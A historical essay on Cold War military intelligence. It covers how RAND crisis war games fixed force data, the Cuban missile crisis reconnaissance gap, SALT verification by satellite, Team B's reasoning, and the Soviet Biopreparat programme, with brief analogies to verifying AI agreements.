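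If a game had used the older official estimate, Blue would have overrated the danger, as the real government had. Red would have been wrong too, because its players were Americans using American figures. A Red team that believes it has 100 launchers may hold out over Berlin for longer than a Soviet leader who knows he has four. The organisers might then have concluded that Soviet leaders would be stubborn in a Berlin crisis, when the Red team had held out because of the figure in the fact book.

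Nobody in the room could have corrected such a mistake, since Control would have believed the same figure and everyone would have treated it as fact throughout the game. When Control instead knows the truth and deliberately tells a team something false, it can see when the team discovers the error and discuss it afterwards.

The Joint War Games Agency, part of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, began its political-military games in 1962. Mobley considered these games untypical of a period in which defence officials preferred calculation. An agency inside the Pentagon could presumably take its figures from current intelligence, so its players would have had better information than a university could offer, along with any errors in the official estimates. The quality of the figures also depended on the game's subject. In a game about Vietnam, such as SIGMA I-64, players would have wanted to know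 about guerrillas and the men and supplies reaching them from the north, and a satellite that could find a missile complex was not much help with that.

### Three European crises

Averch and Lavin wrote the fullest published account of force information in these games. Their August 1964 paper describes three exercises that RAND ran for the US Air Force, using procedures designed by William Jones, who later wrote RAND's guide to free-form gaming. The organisers wanted to learn how political and military constraints affect decisions in a crisis, and what forces a president might need in one. They set all three crises in Europe between 1966 and 1969, and let the players escalate as far as general nuclear war.

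Three or four people spent two to four weeks preparing each exercise and acting as Control. They wrote a detailed scenario, drew maps and compiled reference data on military resources. In the first exercise, the North Flank, the documents and wall maps covered both NATO and Soviet forces, and two retired officers were there to advise. A player who wanted to know how many aircraft the Soviets had nearby could look it up or ask.

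The organisers changed the structure each time to correct what had gone wrong before.

| | North Flank | Central Front | South Flank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing time | Two successive afternoons | Five successive mornings | Two weeks, with Blue and Red on alternate mornings |
| Blue team | Five players for the United States and Norway | United States only; a captain had to obtain one decision, usually by a vote | President and Secretary of State in one section, Secretary of Defense and Chief of Staff in another |
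| Red team | Five players for the Soviet Union | Soviet Union only, also with a captain | Soviet Union, with no internal roles |
| What a team learned of the other's plans | Everything, in open seminars between rounds | Control's description of events, and messages that Control let through | As in the Central Front, but each team could respond directly to the other's plans |
| The organisers' main complaints | No time to agree on a plan; open discussion distorted the secret planning; no real diplomacy | Too little time for research; plans went out of date when the clock jumped; Control knew too much | Blue's two sections communicated badly; Red needed roles as well |

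By the second exercise, the organisers had learned to keep plans secret. A Central Front team could make covert moves, and could even design one to leak, but it had to tell Control its real aim. Averch and Lavin did not mention any team using such moves to hide a force from its opponent.

In the South Flank exercise, Blue's political section, which had the final say, complained that it could not get the military facts it needed quickly enough. Blue's military section felt that it saw Red only through Control and the political section. Neither section reported that the figures themselves were wrong.

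The organisers also fixed the strategic balance. In all three exercises it was "by hypothesis, one of stable mutual deterrence", meaning that each side could absorb a nuclear first strike and still do unacceptable damage to the other. Averch and Lavin also called this strategic parity, although it does not require equal numbers. If 100 surviving missiles are enough to do unacceptable damage, a side left with 100 and a side left with 1,000 both meet the definition. Near the crisis, the United States was always at a military disadvantage. Players therefore knew which side was stronger there and that neither could escape disaster in a general war.

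Players still misread intent. In the North Flank and Central Front exercises, Red seized territory or tried to change the legal status of Berlin, and Blue refused to negotiate until Red had restored the original position. Blue generally began with small escalations. Its players argued that a small step would test Red's intentions at little risk and give Red a chance to back down. Red replied to each step with a similar one, a policy that required no calculation about Blue. Blue took the replies as evidence that more pressure at that level was useless, and then made much larger moves without testing Red's intentions again.

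Red was usually willing to settle for small political gains. It also seemed ready to withdraw once it understood that Blue would accept very heavy losses, but Blue had trouble convincing it of this. Averch and Lavin blamed the difficulty partly on parity, which made extreme threats hard to believe, and partly on the restrictions on communication.

Under those restrictions, ambassadors could not talk privately, and neither side could use an informal contact whom it might later disown. All communication went through Control as formal notes or "hot line" messages, and teams had little opportunity to find out what a note meant. They therefore tended to read a note without a military move as a sign of weakness, which it sometimes was. Waiting or trying to calm things down also tended to look weak. Each team thus had a reason to combine diplomacy with force, which the other team took as a sign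 of willingness to escalate.

Control knew everything both sides were doing and also played every other country. In the South Flank exercise, Blue heard that an important third country had not answered a diplomatic note, while Red heard that the same country's loyalty was wavering. Each team drew conclusions from what it heard, and Red told Control it was prepared to yield to Blue's terms. Control then changed the third country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue. Averch and Lavin remarked that both teams' conclusions were wrong, but only because of what Control did afterwards. Control did leave the players with false beliefs here, although these were about a country's loyalty.

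Because Red knew Blue's forces, Blue could be unpredictable only in how it behaved. Some players wanted to escalate in sudden large jumps so that Red could not calculate the risk. Under mutual deterrence, this meant persuading Red that Blue would act irrationally, out of all proportion to its interests, but teams in the games tended to dismiss apparently irrational moves as bluff. Real governments can also leave a rival unsure what weapons they have, as Khrushchev did in 1959 when he claimed to be mass-producing ICBMs. Neither team in the RAND exercises could easily make a similar claim, because its opponent had the reference data.

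### SAFE: choosing forces over ten years

Forces did change in another RAND game, SAFE (Strategy and Force Evaluation), in which two sides planned their nuclear forces over ten years. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, record that RAND played it six times in 1962, by hand and without role-playing. It was meant to work out the rational consequences of given policies, budgets and "(limited) intelligence information". Because each side had only limited knowledge of what the other was doing, SAFE is the closest early example of hidden development in a game.

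Hoffman, Averch and colleagues (1963), in *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capability in Central War, 1970*, explain that each side decided on research and development, procurement, deployment and plans for nuclear strikes. Six documented cases covered a range of American aims, from a force that could only retaliate to one that could destroy most of the Soviet force in a first strike. American budgets ranged from well below actual spending to about three times that amount, and Soviet aims and budgets varied over a similar range. RAND then roughly calculated how the resulting forces would perform in wars that broke out at various times and in various ways.

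In their summary, Brown and Paxson call the intelligence limited, but they do not give the rule that decided what each side learned about the other's purchases, or when. Hoffman and colleagues list objectives, budgets and bureaucratic efficiency among the things RAND varied, but not the quality of intelligence. Both descriptions therefore leave out whether a side could see the other's research or only its finished weapons, which is the central detail for hidden development.

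An invented example shows how much the rule could matter. Red starts developing a new missile at the beginning of year 1 and buys 100 a year from year 4. Blue needs three years to develop a defence. If Blue learns of the research when it begins, the defence is ready at the start of year 4, just before the first missiles arrive. If Blue is told only about weapons in service, and gets that report at the end of year 4, the defence is not ready until the end of year 7. Red then has 400 missiles, even though budgets and technology are the same in both cases.

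SAFE had other limits as a model of secret development. When Brown and Paxson compared the game's forces with those the two countries actually built, they attributed the differences partly to the players' overly limited menu of choices and partly to technology that nobody had foreseen. If a side chooses secretly from a list its opponent also knows, the choice may surprise the opponent, who can still prepare for everything on the list. But the list cannot include a weapon that the designers have not imagined. Designers of AI exercises have since faced the same difficulty.

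Brown and Paxson gave another reason why the game's forces diverged from the real ones: it allowed weapons to be developed and retired unrealistically fast. Faster development shortens the time a project can stay secret, so the game may have understated how long a real government could go without knowing. These errors matter less if, as Brown and Paxson say, RAND played SAFE for orientation and not to forecast. However, Mobley drew from their history the claim, made in the game, that a country's strategic force needs could be "calculated with reasonable precision", which is a confident claim about a calculation that depended on what the Soviets would do.

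Some of the same researchers had been much less confident about Soviet plans. Averch and Lavin had both helped write the 1963 report with Hoffman, which questioned whether strategic symmetry was inevitable. The report considered three possible Soviet forces for 1970. American weapons might destroy many of the land-based missiles in one, would need substantial improvements to counter another, and could not prevent the third from doing great damage to the United States. The researchers argued that they needed to know not only what they would build if they were the Soviets, but also whether the Soviets would build it, how fast, how well they would protect it and where they would stop.

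A year later, in their account of the crisis exercises, Averch and Lavin described parity as a hypothesis of the games. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since planners choosing weapons for 1970 wanted to know how much the Soviet force might vary, while the organisers of a crisis exercise needed a single balance before play began. But the players in the European crises never had to face the uncertainty that these researchers had examined in their earlier report.

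### The search for a planted error

In no game known from the open record of these years did Control plant a false estimate of the enemy's forces or make a team spend resources on reconnaissance. Control could have planted a false estimate easily. In the South Flank exercise, as Averch and Lavin describe it, Control told Blue and Red different things about the same country, and a wrong missile count would have needed only an extra line in one team's briefing.

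The gap is weak evidence that nobody tried, because the published accounts leave out important papers. Averch and Lavin wrote about method, left the substantive results to later reports, and did not reproduce the reference data. RAND issued the 1963 report by Hoffman and colleagues as a secret document, and the report refers readers to separate memoranda for the six SAFE cases.

The Hoover Institution's Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative keeps a public archive that includes declassified government games. The institution's catalogue lists SIGMA games and labels a small number of items as declassified. It covers only released papers, so it cannot show what share of the record remains closed. The available record therefore cannot prove that designers never planted an error, just as the analysts who had searched only part of the Soviet Union for missile sites could not rule out sites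 elsewhere.

### Two readings of fixed force data

There is a good case for giving both teams the same reliable figures. Barringer and Whaley concluded that a game was best at isolating and stressing one subject or assumption in an otherwise familiar world. If Control gives Blue a false missile count and Blue backs down, the cause might be the count, the diplomacy or a forceful Secretary of State, and one play of the game cannot show which. Averch and Lavin kept the forces fixed and saw similar behaviour in all three exercises. This made it easier to connect the misreadings with the narrow channels of communication, though they could not be sure how much was due to the European setting.

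Fixed figures also suited the Air Force, which wanted to know what extra forces a president would ask for. The games repeatedly pointed to the rapid movement of troops, aircraft and supplies, and to heavy equipment stored in advance. That conclusion would have been harder to reach if the teams had spent their time arguing about the forces already in place.

Fixed figures also limit the kinds of mistake players can make. If everyone knows what forces each side has, teams can still be wrong about intentions, allies and timing, so those are the mistakes the organisers will find. Washington had a false picture of Soviet missiles for four years, and the most dangerous crisis of the period began with a secret deployment. Yet a reader of the game papers could conclude that crises result mostly from bad communication.

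Averch and Lavin quoted Kennedy's later remark that the two governments had been far out of contact before the Soviet missiles went to Cuba, to show how governments misjudge each other's intentions. The crisis did involve such a misjudgment, since Khrushchev expected the United States to accept the missiles. But Kennedy also said that Khrushchev must have thought "he could do it in secret". Khrushchev's plan depended on American ignorance of his forces as well as on a mistaken view of American resolve, and the RAND exercises dealt only with mistaken views of resolve.

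Averch and Lavin denied that their games could predict crises, and wrote that no amount of imagination in designing a game could compensate for the role of surprise in real life. Within those limits, fixed figures were a reasonable choice for studying how a team makes decisions, but they were a poor basis for conclusions about why crises begin, because the design had removed one possible cause before play started.

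Designers could have tested how much the figures mattered. In 1959 Bloomfield had suggested running several games at the same time and comparing the results. Designers could have done this with the rival forecasts of August 1960, giving two Blue teams the same scenario but telling one to expect the Army and Navy's 200 Soviet launchers and the other the Air Force's 700. Control would have run both crises with the same Soviet force. One pair of games would not have proved much, since teams differ anyway, but if the higher figure had made no difference in several pairs, the organisers would have had a reason to keep the forces fixed.

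## 1961 to 1991: what photographs settled and what they missed

In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the United States sharply cut its estimate of Soviet ICBMs. Khrushchev wanted Western troops out of the city, and his demand was threatening largely because his missile force was thought to be strong. The Kennedy administration had to decide whether to tell him that it no longer believed this.

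### The Gilpatric speech

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, spoke to the Business Council, a group of company heads, at Hot Springs in Virginia. According to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said the United States had 600 heavy bombers, a larger number of medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight, and nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds "in the tens of thousands". After a Soviet surprise attack, he said, the United States could still do at least as much damage as the Soviets could do by striking first with everything they had.

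Gilpatric gave no number for Soviet missiles and did not explain how Washington had learned about them. He came closest to explaining when he said, in a remark quoted in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman*, that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts. Khrushchev could check the comparison against his own figures and see that the bluff had failed. He would have learned much more about what American cameras could photograph from a list of photographed sites.

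Gilpatric said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986) that the speech had two aims. The administration wanted to convince Moscow that it would meet any threat to Berlin. It also wanted its NATO allies to accept "flexible response", the doctrine of answering an attack at its own level before turning to large nuclear weapons, which meant paying for more conventional forces. McGeorge Bundy wrote parts of the speech, Dean Rusk made changes and Kennedy read it in advance. Gilpatric thought the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

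It is harder to show that the speech helped in Berlin. Khrushchev had dropped his year-end deadline for a settlement on 17 October, four days before the speech, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie a week after it.

Some Americans came to think the speech had done harm. In *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, Daniel Ellsberg (2022), a RAND analyst who advised the Pentagon, accepted part of the blame for "greasing the skids" toward the Cuban crisis. The argument is that Khrushchev had been using claims about missiles as a substitute for having them. Once Washington had publicly dismissed the claims, he needed real weapons that could reach the United States. His new ICBMs were not ready in quantity, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles. The September 1961 estimate published by the State Department Office of the Historian put their launchers at 250 to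 300, mostly within range of Europe. Moving some of these missiles to Cuba would bring American cities within range.

The numbers fit this argument. Norris's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) counts about 42 Soviet ICBMs able to reach the United States in October 1962, against as many as 182 American ICBMs in operation during the alert. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the Cuban deployment, recalled that Khrushchev knew he was behind in strategic nuclear forces by about 17 to 1. The Soviets sent Cuba warheads for 60 medium- and intermediate-range missiles. If all 60 had reached their launchers, they would have more than doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit the United States.

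But Khrushchev had always known his own numbers, and the lower American estimate had already reached the newspapers in September. All he could learn from the speech was that the US government was now willing to state the estimate officially. The General Staff presented its plan for Cuba on 24 May 1962, seven months after the speech. That plan also included 80 nuclear cruise missiles with a range of only 111 miles, which could do almost nothing to correct the strategic balance but would be very useful against troops landing on a beach. Khrushchev had some reason to expect such a landing, since the United States had backed the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and was running Operation Mongoose, a secret campaign to bring down Fidel Castro. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, says Mongoose played a significant part in bringing on the crisis.

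The mixture of weapons suggests that Khrushchev wanted both to defend Cuba and to improve the strategic balance. Gilpatric's speech probably made the second aim more urgent, because Khrushchev could no longer bluff about missiles he didn't have. But the speech is a weak explanation for why he chose Cuba, and he would have been just as far behind without it.

### An estimate without a dissent

In July 1962 Soviet ships began carrying weapons and men to Cuba in unprecedented numbers. A U-2 photographed SA-2 anti-aircraft missile sites there on 29 August. On 19 September the intelligence agencies approved SNIE 85-3-62, whose conclusions appear in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The drafters thought the Soviets valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and were arming it to deter an American attack. They recognised that medium- and intermediate-range missiles there would give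 Moscow "considerable military advantage", but they thought a submarine base was more likely and judged either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

Soviet missiles were already arriving in Cuba. Two months later, Richard Lehman, a CIA officer, reviewed the failure in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962). He pointed out that no agency had dissented and that all of them had been badly wrong about the risk Moscow would accept. He also criticised them for giving too little weight to the speed of the build-up and the likelihood that Soviet crews were operating the new equipment. The agencies had in mind the slow military aid programmes for Egypt and Iraq.

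The drafters had relied partly on precedent, since they believed Moscow had never put such missiles even in Eastern Europe. Historians later learned from Soviet and German records that the Soviet army had stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany for some months in 1959. The agencies in 1962 evidently did not know this or did not believe it, so their failure to detect that deployment reinforced the belief that Moscow did not make such deployments.

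John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, disagreed with his own agencies and cabled his objections from his honeymoon on the French Riviera. He could not see why the Soviets would build such expensive air defences unless they had something to hide, and suggested it might be medium-range missiles. He was right, though he had no better evidence than the drafters. The Soviets had supplied the same anti-aircraft missile to other friendly governments without also sending ballistic missiles. Holland adds that McCone had made himself less persuasive in August by proposing a staged provocation at Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba, as a pretext for overthrowing Castro.

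### Five weeks without pictures

American aircraft stopped photographing western Cuba at about the time the missiles arrived. On 30 August a U-2 strayed over Soviet territory at Sakhalin, and about ten days later China shot down another that had flown from Taiwan. At a White House meeting on 10 September, Rusk objected to long flights over Cuba. The group settled on four shorter missions, two over the sea and two across small parts of the island, all avoiding the known SA-2 sites.

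The Soviets had begun by building SA-2 sites around the areas where the ballistic missiles would go, so when Washington kept its pilots away from the air defences, it also kept them away from those areas. Bad weather then prolonged the programme. The CIA launched a U-2 only if it expected less than 25 per cent cloud, and Lehman counted 20 unsuitable days out of the 26 it took to finish the four missions. A reconnaissance satellite pass over Cuba at the end of September produced poor results, mainly because of cloud.

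Lehman and Holland disagree about who was responsible. Lehman found that Kennedy authorised everything the responsible committee requested. Holland replies, in effect, that the planners had stopped asking for flights over the defended areas because Rusk and Bundy had made clear they would refuse. Both accounts can be true, and records of requests and approvals are a poor guide to which requests people thought worth making.

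Two Cubans saw the missiles before anyone photographed them. One saw a convoy carrying long canvas-covered objects through Havana on 12 September, and the other saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, in the west, on 17 September. Their reports reached Washington later that month. Analysts had good reason to be wary, because the CIA already had 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all false or mistaken. This time the details matched, and by 3 October the analysts had marked San Cristóbal as a suspected missile site and asked for photographs.

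McCone had returned by then and pressed for flights over western Cuba. The committee approved one on 9 October, but cloud delayed the U-2 for several days, and it took its pictures on 14 October. Lehman estimated that 17 September was the earliest date a flight could have detected missile equipment there. The first nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October, so a flight on 17 September might have given Kennedy more than two weeks to act before they arrived.

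The pictures were also clear because the Soviets did so little to hide the missile sites. According to Heitchue (2022), they did not camouflage such sites at home and gave little thought to doing so in Cuba, although they knew all about the U-2. Secret manuals supplied by Oleg Penkovsky helped analysts interpret the pictures, as documents collected by the National Security Archive show.

### What was on the island

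The Soviets called the two ballistic missiles the R-12 and the R-14. Analysts identified the R-12, which had a range of about 1,100 nautical miles, on 16 October. The R-14 could fly roughly twice as far. The figures for what was in Cuba come mainly from Soviet documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published in English. McNamara's figure for Soviet personnel comes from Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010).

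| | What Washington estimated or saw | What was there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-12 missiles | 16 or possibly 24 on 16 October; 33 seen by the end of the month | 36, and six more for training |
| R-12 launch sites | Six sites with 24 launchers | 24 launchers |
| R-14 missiles | Three sites under construction; no missiles seen | No missiles; the ships carrying them turned back |
| Soviet troops | 6,000 to 8,000 "technicians" | Almost 43,000 troops |
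| Warheads for these missiles | None located | 36 for the R-12s; 24 for the R-14s, still aboard ship |
| Tactical nuclear warheads | None identified | 98 |

The photo interpreters did best with launch sites, which were large and did not move, and fairly well with missiles. They underestimated troops by a factor of five to seven, and the daily reports to Kennedy suggest why. In August analysts noted that five Soviet passenger ships had arrived with room for about 3,000 people. In September two more passenger ships raised the estimate to about 4,200. The Soviets had also packed soldiers below the decks of cargo ships, so counting passenger berths was bound to miss most of them.

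The interpreters never found the warheads. Kennedy asked repeatedly where they were, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, in which the journalist Michael Dobbs compared the original film with the memories of Soviet officers. The analysts guessed that they were at a guarded facility near the port of Mariel. Dobbs found that they were in a store at Bejucal, south of Havana, while Norris places them in vans near the missile sites. It is also unclear what American leaders believed. According to the National Security Archive, military planners assumed that the missile warheads had arrived, whereas Norris writes that McNamara and others believed they had not.

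The 98 tactical warheads were for short-range weapons: 80 for the FKR cruise missile, 12 for a battlefield rocket called the Luna and six bombs for aircraft. American analysts did photograph some of the weapons that would carry them. They mistook the FKR for the Sopka, a coastal defence missile with a conventional warhead. The confusion is understandable, since Soviet engineers had developed both from the same small jet-powered missile. Analysts spotted Lunas on 25 October and knew the rocket could carry either kind of warhead, but most planners discounted the nuclear possibility. (A Defense Intelligence Agency paper did credit Soviet forces in Cuba with a "possible nuclear capability".)

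These warheads stayed in Cuba for more than a month after the settlement of 28 October. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, went to Havana to negotiate with Castro and told him that even inspectors on the ground would find them practically impossible to locate. The Soviets at first meant to leave the warheads there and perhaps hand them over to the Cubans. But Mikoyan came to think Castro was too difficult to control, and on 1 December the last of the warheads left Mariel on an ordinary-looking cargo ship. American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying. Washington had spent November checking that the missiles were being removed, unaware that it should also have been checking for these warheads.

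### An invasion against an uncounted force

The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes and an invasion on 27 October. Their planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days if no nuclear weapons were used, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The planners assumed a much smaller Soviet force than the 43,000 soldiers on the island, who had tanks, aircraft and short-range rockets. Because troops were counted as technicians, the plan may have made too little provision for fighting them.

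The nuclear weapons would have mattered more. The Soviets could have used the Lunas while the invaders' ships, men and supplies were crowded around a few beaches, which is when an invasion force is most vulnerable. McNamara put the yield of their warheads at 6 to 12 kilotons in remarks reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992), so each had about half the power of the Hiroshima bomb or a little more. Some of the FKRs were within 15 miles of Guantánamo and could have destroyed the base within minutes. Washington had refused an admiral's request to give the invaders battlefield nuclear weapons of their own.

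On 2 November, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that there was no experience from which to estimate casualties if the defenders used nuclear weapons. He said American losses might be very heavy at first, but the United States would respond at once with "overwhelming nuclear force against military targets" and so end the heavy losses quickly. Taylor was thinking about a launcher or two and did not know that there were 98 warheads. He also did not discuss what Moscow would do after the United States had used nuclear weapons on thousands of Soviet soldiers.

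Nobody disputes that the Soviet troops had the physical means to fire these weapons, but sources differ on whether they would have. Gribkov said in 1992 that Moscow had given the Soviet commander oral permission to use them against an American landing. A written order would have allowed this if he lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. On 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval. The National Security Archive concludes that the troops would almost certainly have used the weapons anyway, while Norris says only that desperate soldiers might have.

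Historians still cannot say exactly when even the missiles that the Americans counted became operational. Major General Igor Statsenko, who commanded them, reported that all 24 launchers could have fired on 27 October. Norris, also citing Statsenko, says only six to eight missiles were operational the next day. The two figures may rest on different definitions of readiness. The date matters because McNamara had wanted any air strike to come before the missiles were operational.

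Washington greatly overestimated the Soviet ICBM force in 1961, but in Cuba it underestimated almost everything it could not photograph. Because the Americans did not know about the tactical nuclear weapons there, those weapons did nothing to deter an invasion, and an attack looked less dangerous than it was.

### Counting by treaty

Ten years later the two governments based an arms agreement on what cameras could count. They had started the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, when satellites were already photographing missile fields regularly. The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors to its bases, so each side had to check the other from outside.

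The Interim Agreement of May 1972 relied on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's systems or impede them through deliberate concealment. This was a large change for Moscow, whose diplomats in the early 1960s had condemned satellite photography as espionage. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, for example by moving work outdoors where a satellite could watch it.

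The agreement barred both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers for five years. Negotiators chose to limit launchers because a silo is a large concrete-lined hole that takes months to dig, while a spare missile can be stored in a shed and a warhead is hidden inside the missile's nose. The agreement froze about 1,054 American and 1,600 Soviet ICBM launchers, though its text gave neither figure. American delegates had supplied the numbers for both sides during the talks, and a Soviet general reportedly asked them not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues, who were not supposed to know about them.

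The number of launchers soon became a poor measure of strength because both countries were developing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. A photograph of a closed silo could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried. In 1979 the United States still had 1,054 ICBM launchers, but 550 of them held missiles with three warheads. That gave it 550 × 3 + 504, or 2,154 ICBM warheads, about twice the number of launchers.

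The SALT II treaty of 1979 classified missiles by type because photographs could not show how many warheads each one carried. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several, even if it carried only one. The treaty applied a similar rule to launchers. At two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some silos held single-warhead missiles but looked like the silos for multiple-warhead missiles, so the Soviets had to count all the silos there under the limit on multiple-warhead launchers. The treaty also required certain aircraft to have "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed whether a bomber could carry long-range cruise missiles.

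The type rule worked only if each side could monitor the other's flight tests. Missiles under test radioed measurements to the ground, and foreign listening posts recorded the signals. SALT II banned encrypting these signals when this would impede verification. The two governments also exchanged agreed totals of their missile launchers and heavy bombers, with 2,283 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both sides broadly observed its limits for several years.

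These rules gave up some accuracy so that both sides could check the count. The count might include warheads a government did not have, and the government could still keep spare missiles out of it. The approach worked reasonably well because a silo was a necessary part of the weapon and changed slowly. Anyone verifying AI agreements by counting chips could make the same tradeoff.

Satellites could also detect large violations. In 1983 one photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the breach. Checking what satellites could not see inside bases and missiles took longer. Inspectors began visiting missile bases under a 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles, and the START treaty of July 1991 allowed them to check how many warheads a selected missile carried.

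### Team B and the evidence that was not there

Even with treaty rules, analysts still had to decide what to conclude when satellites found nothing. The missile gap had made them wary of assuming that the Soviets had weapons they could not see, but by the 1970s critics thought they had become too wary. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, compared a decade of the Pentagon's published forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviets had built, and found that nearly all of the forecasts were too low.

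In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let panels of outsiders study the same secret material as the agencies' own analysts and write competing estimates. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which examined Soviet strategic aims. Howard Stoertz, who in 1968 had written the CIA's explanation of the missile-gap errors, led the regular estimate.

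Pipes and his colleagues argued that the agencies counted weapons carefully but paid too little attention to what Soviet officers wrote about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In their view, the analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. This was a serious criticism, and the September 1962 estimate on Cuba was a good example of the fault.

Team B's reasoning about submarine detection was weaker. American missile submarines were hard to find because they were quiet, and the Soviet Union had spent heavily on finding submarines by means other than sound. American intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some without anyone noticing.

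Whether that inference is legitimate depends on what else the analysts know. Suppose, with invented figures, that they start with a 70 per cent chance that a rival has no system, 20 per cent that it has one they would probably see, and 10 per cent that it has one it hides well. They would detect the visible kind nine times out of ten and the hidden kind one time in ten. If they look and find nothing, 70 + 2 + 9 = 81 of the original 100 chances remain. The probability of a well-hidden system rises from 10 per cent to 9/81, or about 11 per cent, but the probability of any system falls from 30 per cent to 11/81, or about 14 per cent.

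So the absence of evidence can make a weapon less likely even while making concealment a more likely explanation among the remaining possibilities. It points towards a weapon only when we would have expected to find some evidence even if there were no weapon. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which they had been writing about eagerly, and correctly told Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Soviet research spending gave Team B a somewhat similar reason for suspicion, but research often fails, and a failed project also leaves a lot of spending and no weapon.

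Later evidence suggests that the panel overestimated Soviet capabilities. Soviet submarines did carry some instruments for detecting another submarine's wake, but no evidence has emerged that these endangered American missile submarines. Team B also expected the Soviets to have about 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, gives the actual number as 235. The organisers had chosen people known for a darker view of Moscow and had set up no panel with a milder one, so the exercise could not show whether outsiders in general would have done better than the agencies.

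### Biopreparat

In 1976 the Soviet Union was hiding an enormous biological weapons programme. It had sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States and Britain. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. At almost the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its own work on them. In 1973 and 1974 it set up an organisation called Biopreparat, officially to develop vaccines, medicines and other products of civilian microbiology.

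Biopreparat did make such products, which is why the cover worked, but it also ran institutes that prepared disease organisms for war. Scientists at Obolensk, near Moscow, worked on bacteria, including plague and anthrax, while those at Koltsovo, in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox. An institute in Leningrad studied how to turn the organisms into fine powders, and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was ready to make tons of anthrax in wartime. By the late 1980s Biopreparat had roughly 30,000 to 40,000 employees at about 40 sites. Including the defence and agriculture ministries' laboratories, the whole programme probably employed about 60,000 people, many of whom knew only their own part.

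In the 1970s American satellites photographed several plants with features that analysts associated with biological weapons work, such as unusual ventilation and guarded storage, and in 1975 an American newspaper reported the suspicion. But the photographs couldn't show whether a plant was making vaccines or weapons, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for either and the building looks the same from above.

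In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The argument lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier taken the meat explanation seriously, then mapped where the victims had been on one day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The laboratory belonged to the defence ministry, so even a correct explanation of the outbreak would not have exposed Biopreparat.

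The disclosure came from people. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain while visiting Paris. He said that Biopreparat's civilian work hid a large weapons programme, that its scientists had developed plague resistant to antibiotics, and that his own institute had worked on spreading germs from cruise missiles. British and American analysts had suspected illegal research and perhaps some production, but nothing of this size or purpose.

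The British and American governments complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied the accusation, and in January 1991 their experts visited four of the institutes. Their hosts had cleaned up and described everything as defensive. The visitors saw chambers for testing germs in the air and equipment for explosions that a vaccine laboratory would have little use for. At Koltsovo a scientist admitted to working with smallpox virus, but his superiors quickly contradicted him. The experts left convinced that the work was offensive, but they had no proof that the Soviet government would have to accept.

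Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He supplied much of what outsiders now know about the programme's total size and wartime production plans. American officials confirmed some of his account in 1995, when they visited Stepnogorsk with Kazakhstan's permission and found ten fermenters holding 20,000 litres each. Specialists have doubted other claims of his, especially those about viruses combining smallpox with other diseases. A defector may know a great deal and still exaggerate, and outsiders had few ways to check what Alibek said about laboratory work.

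Of all the Cold War cases, this one is the closest to the kind of secret research programme that people now fear in AI. Outsiders could see the buildings but not the work inside, which might produce only a small tube of a new strain or a method that someone could memorise. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme for some fifteen years before the West learned its extent, so a large staff does not by itself make a project impossible to hide.

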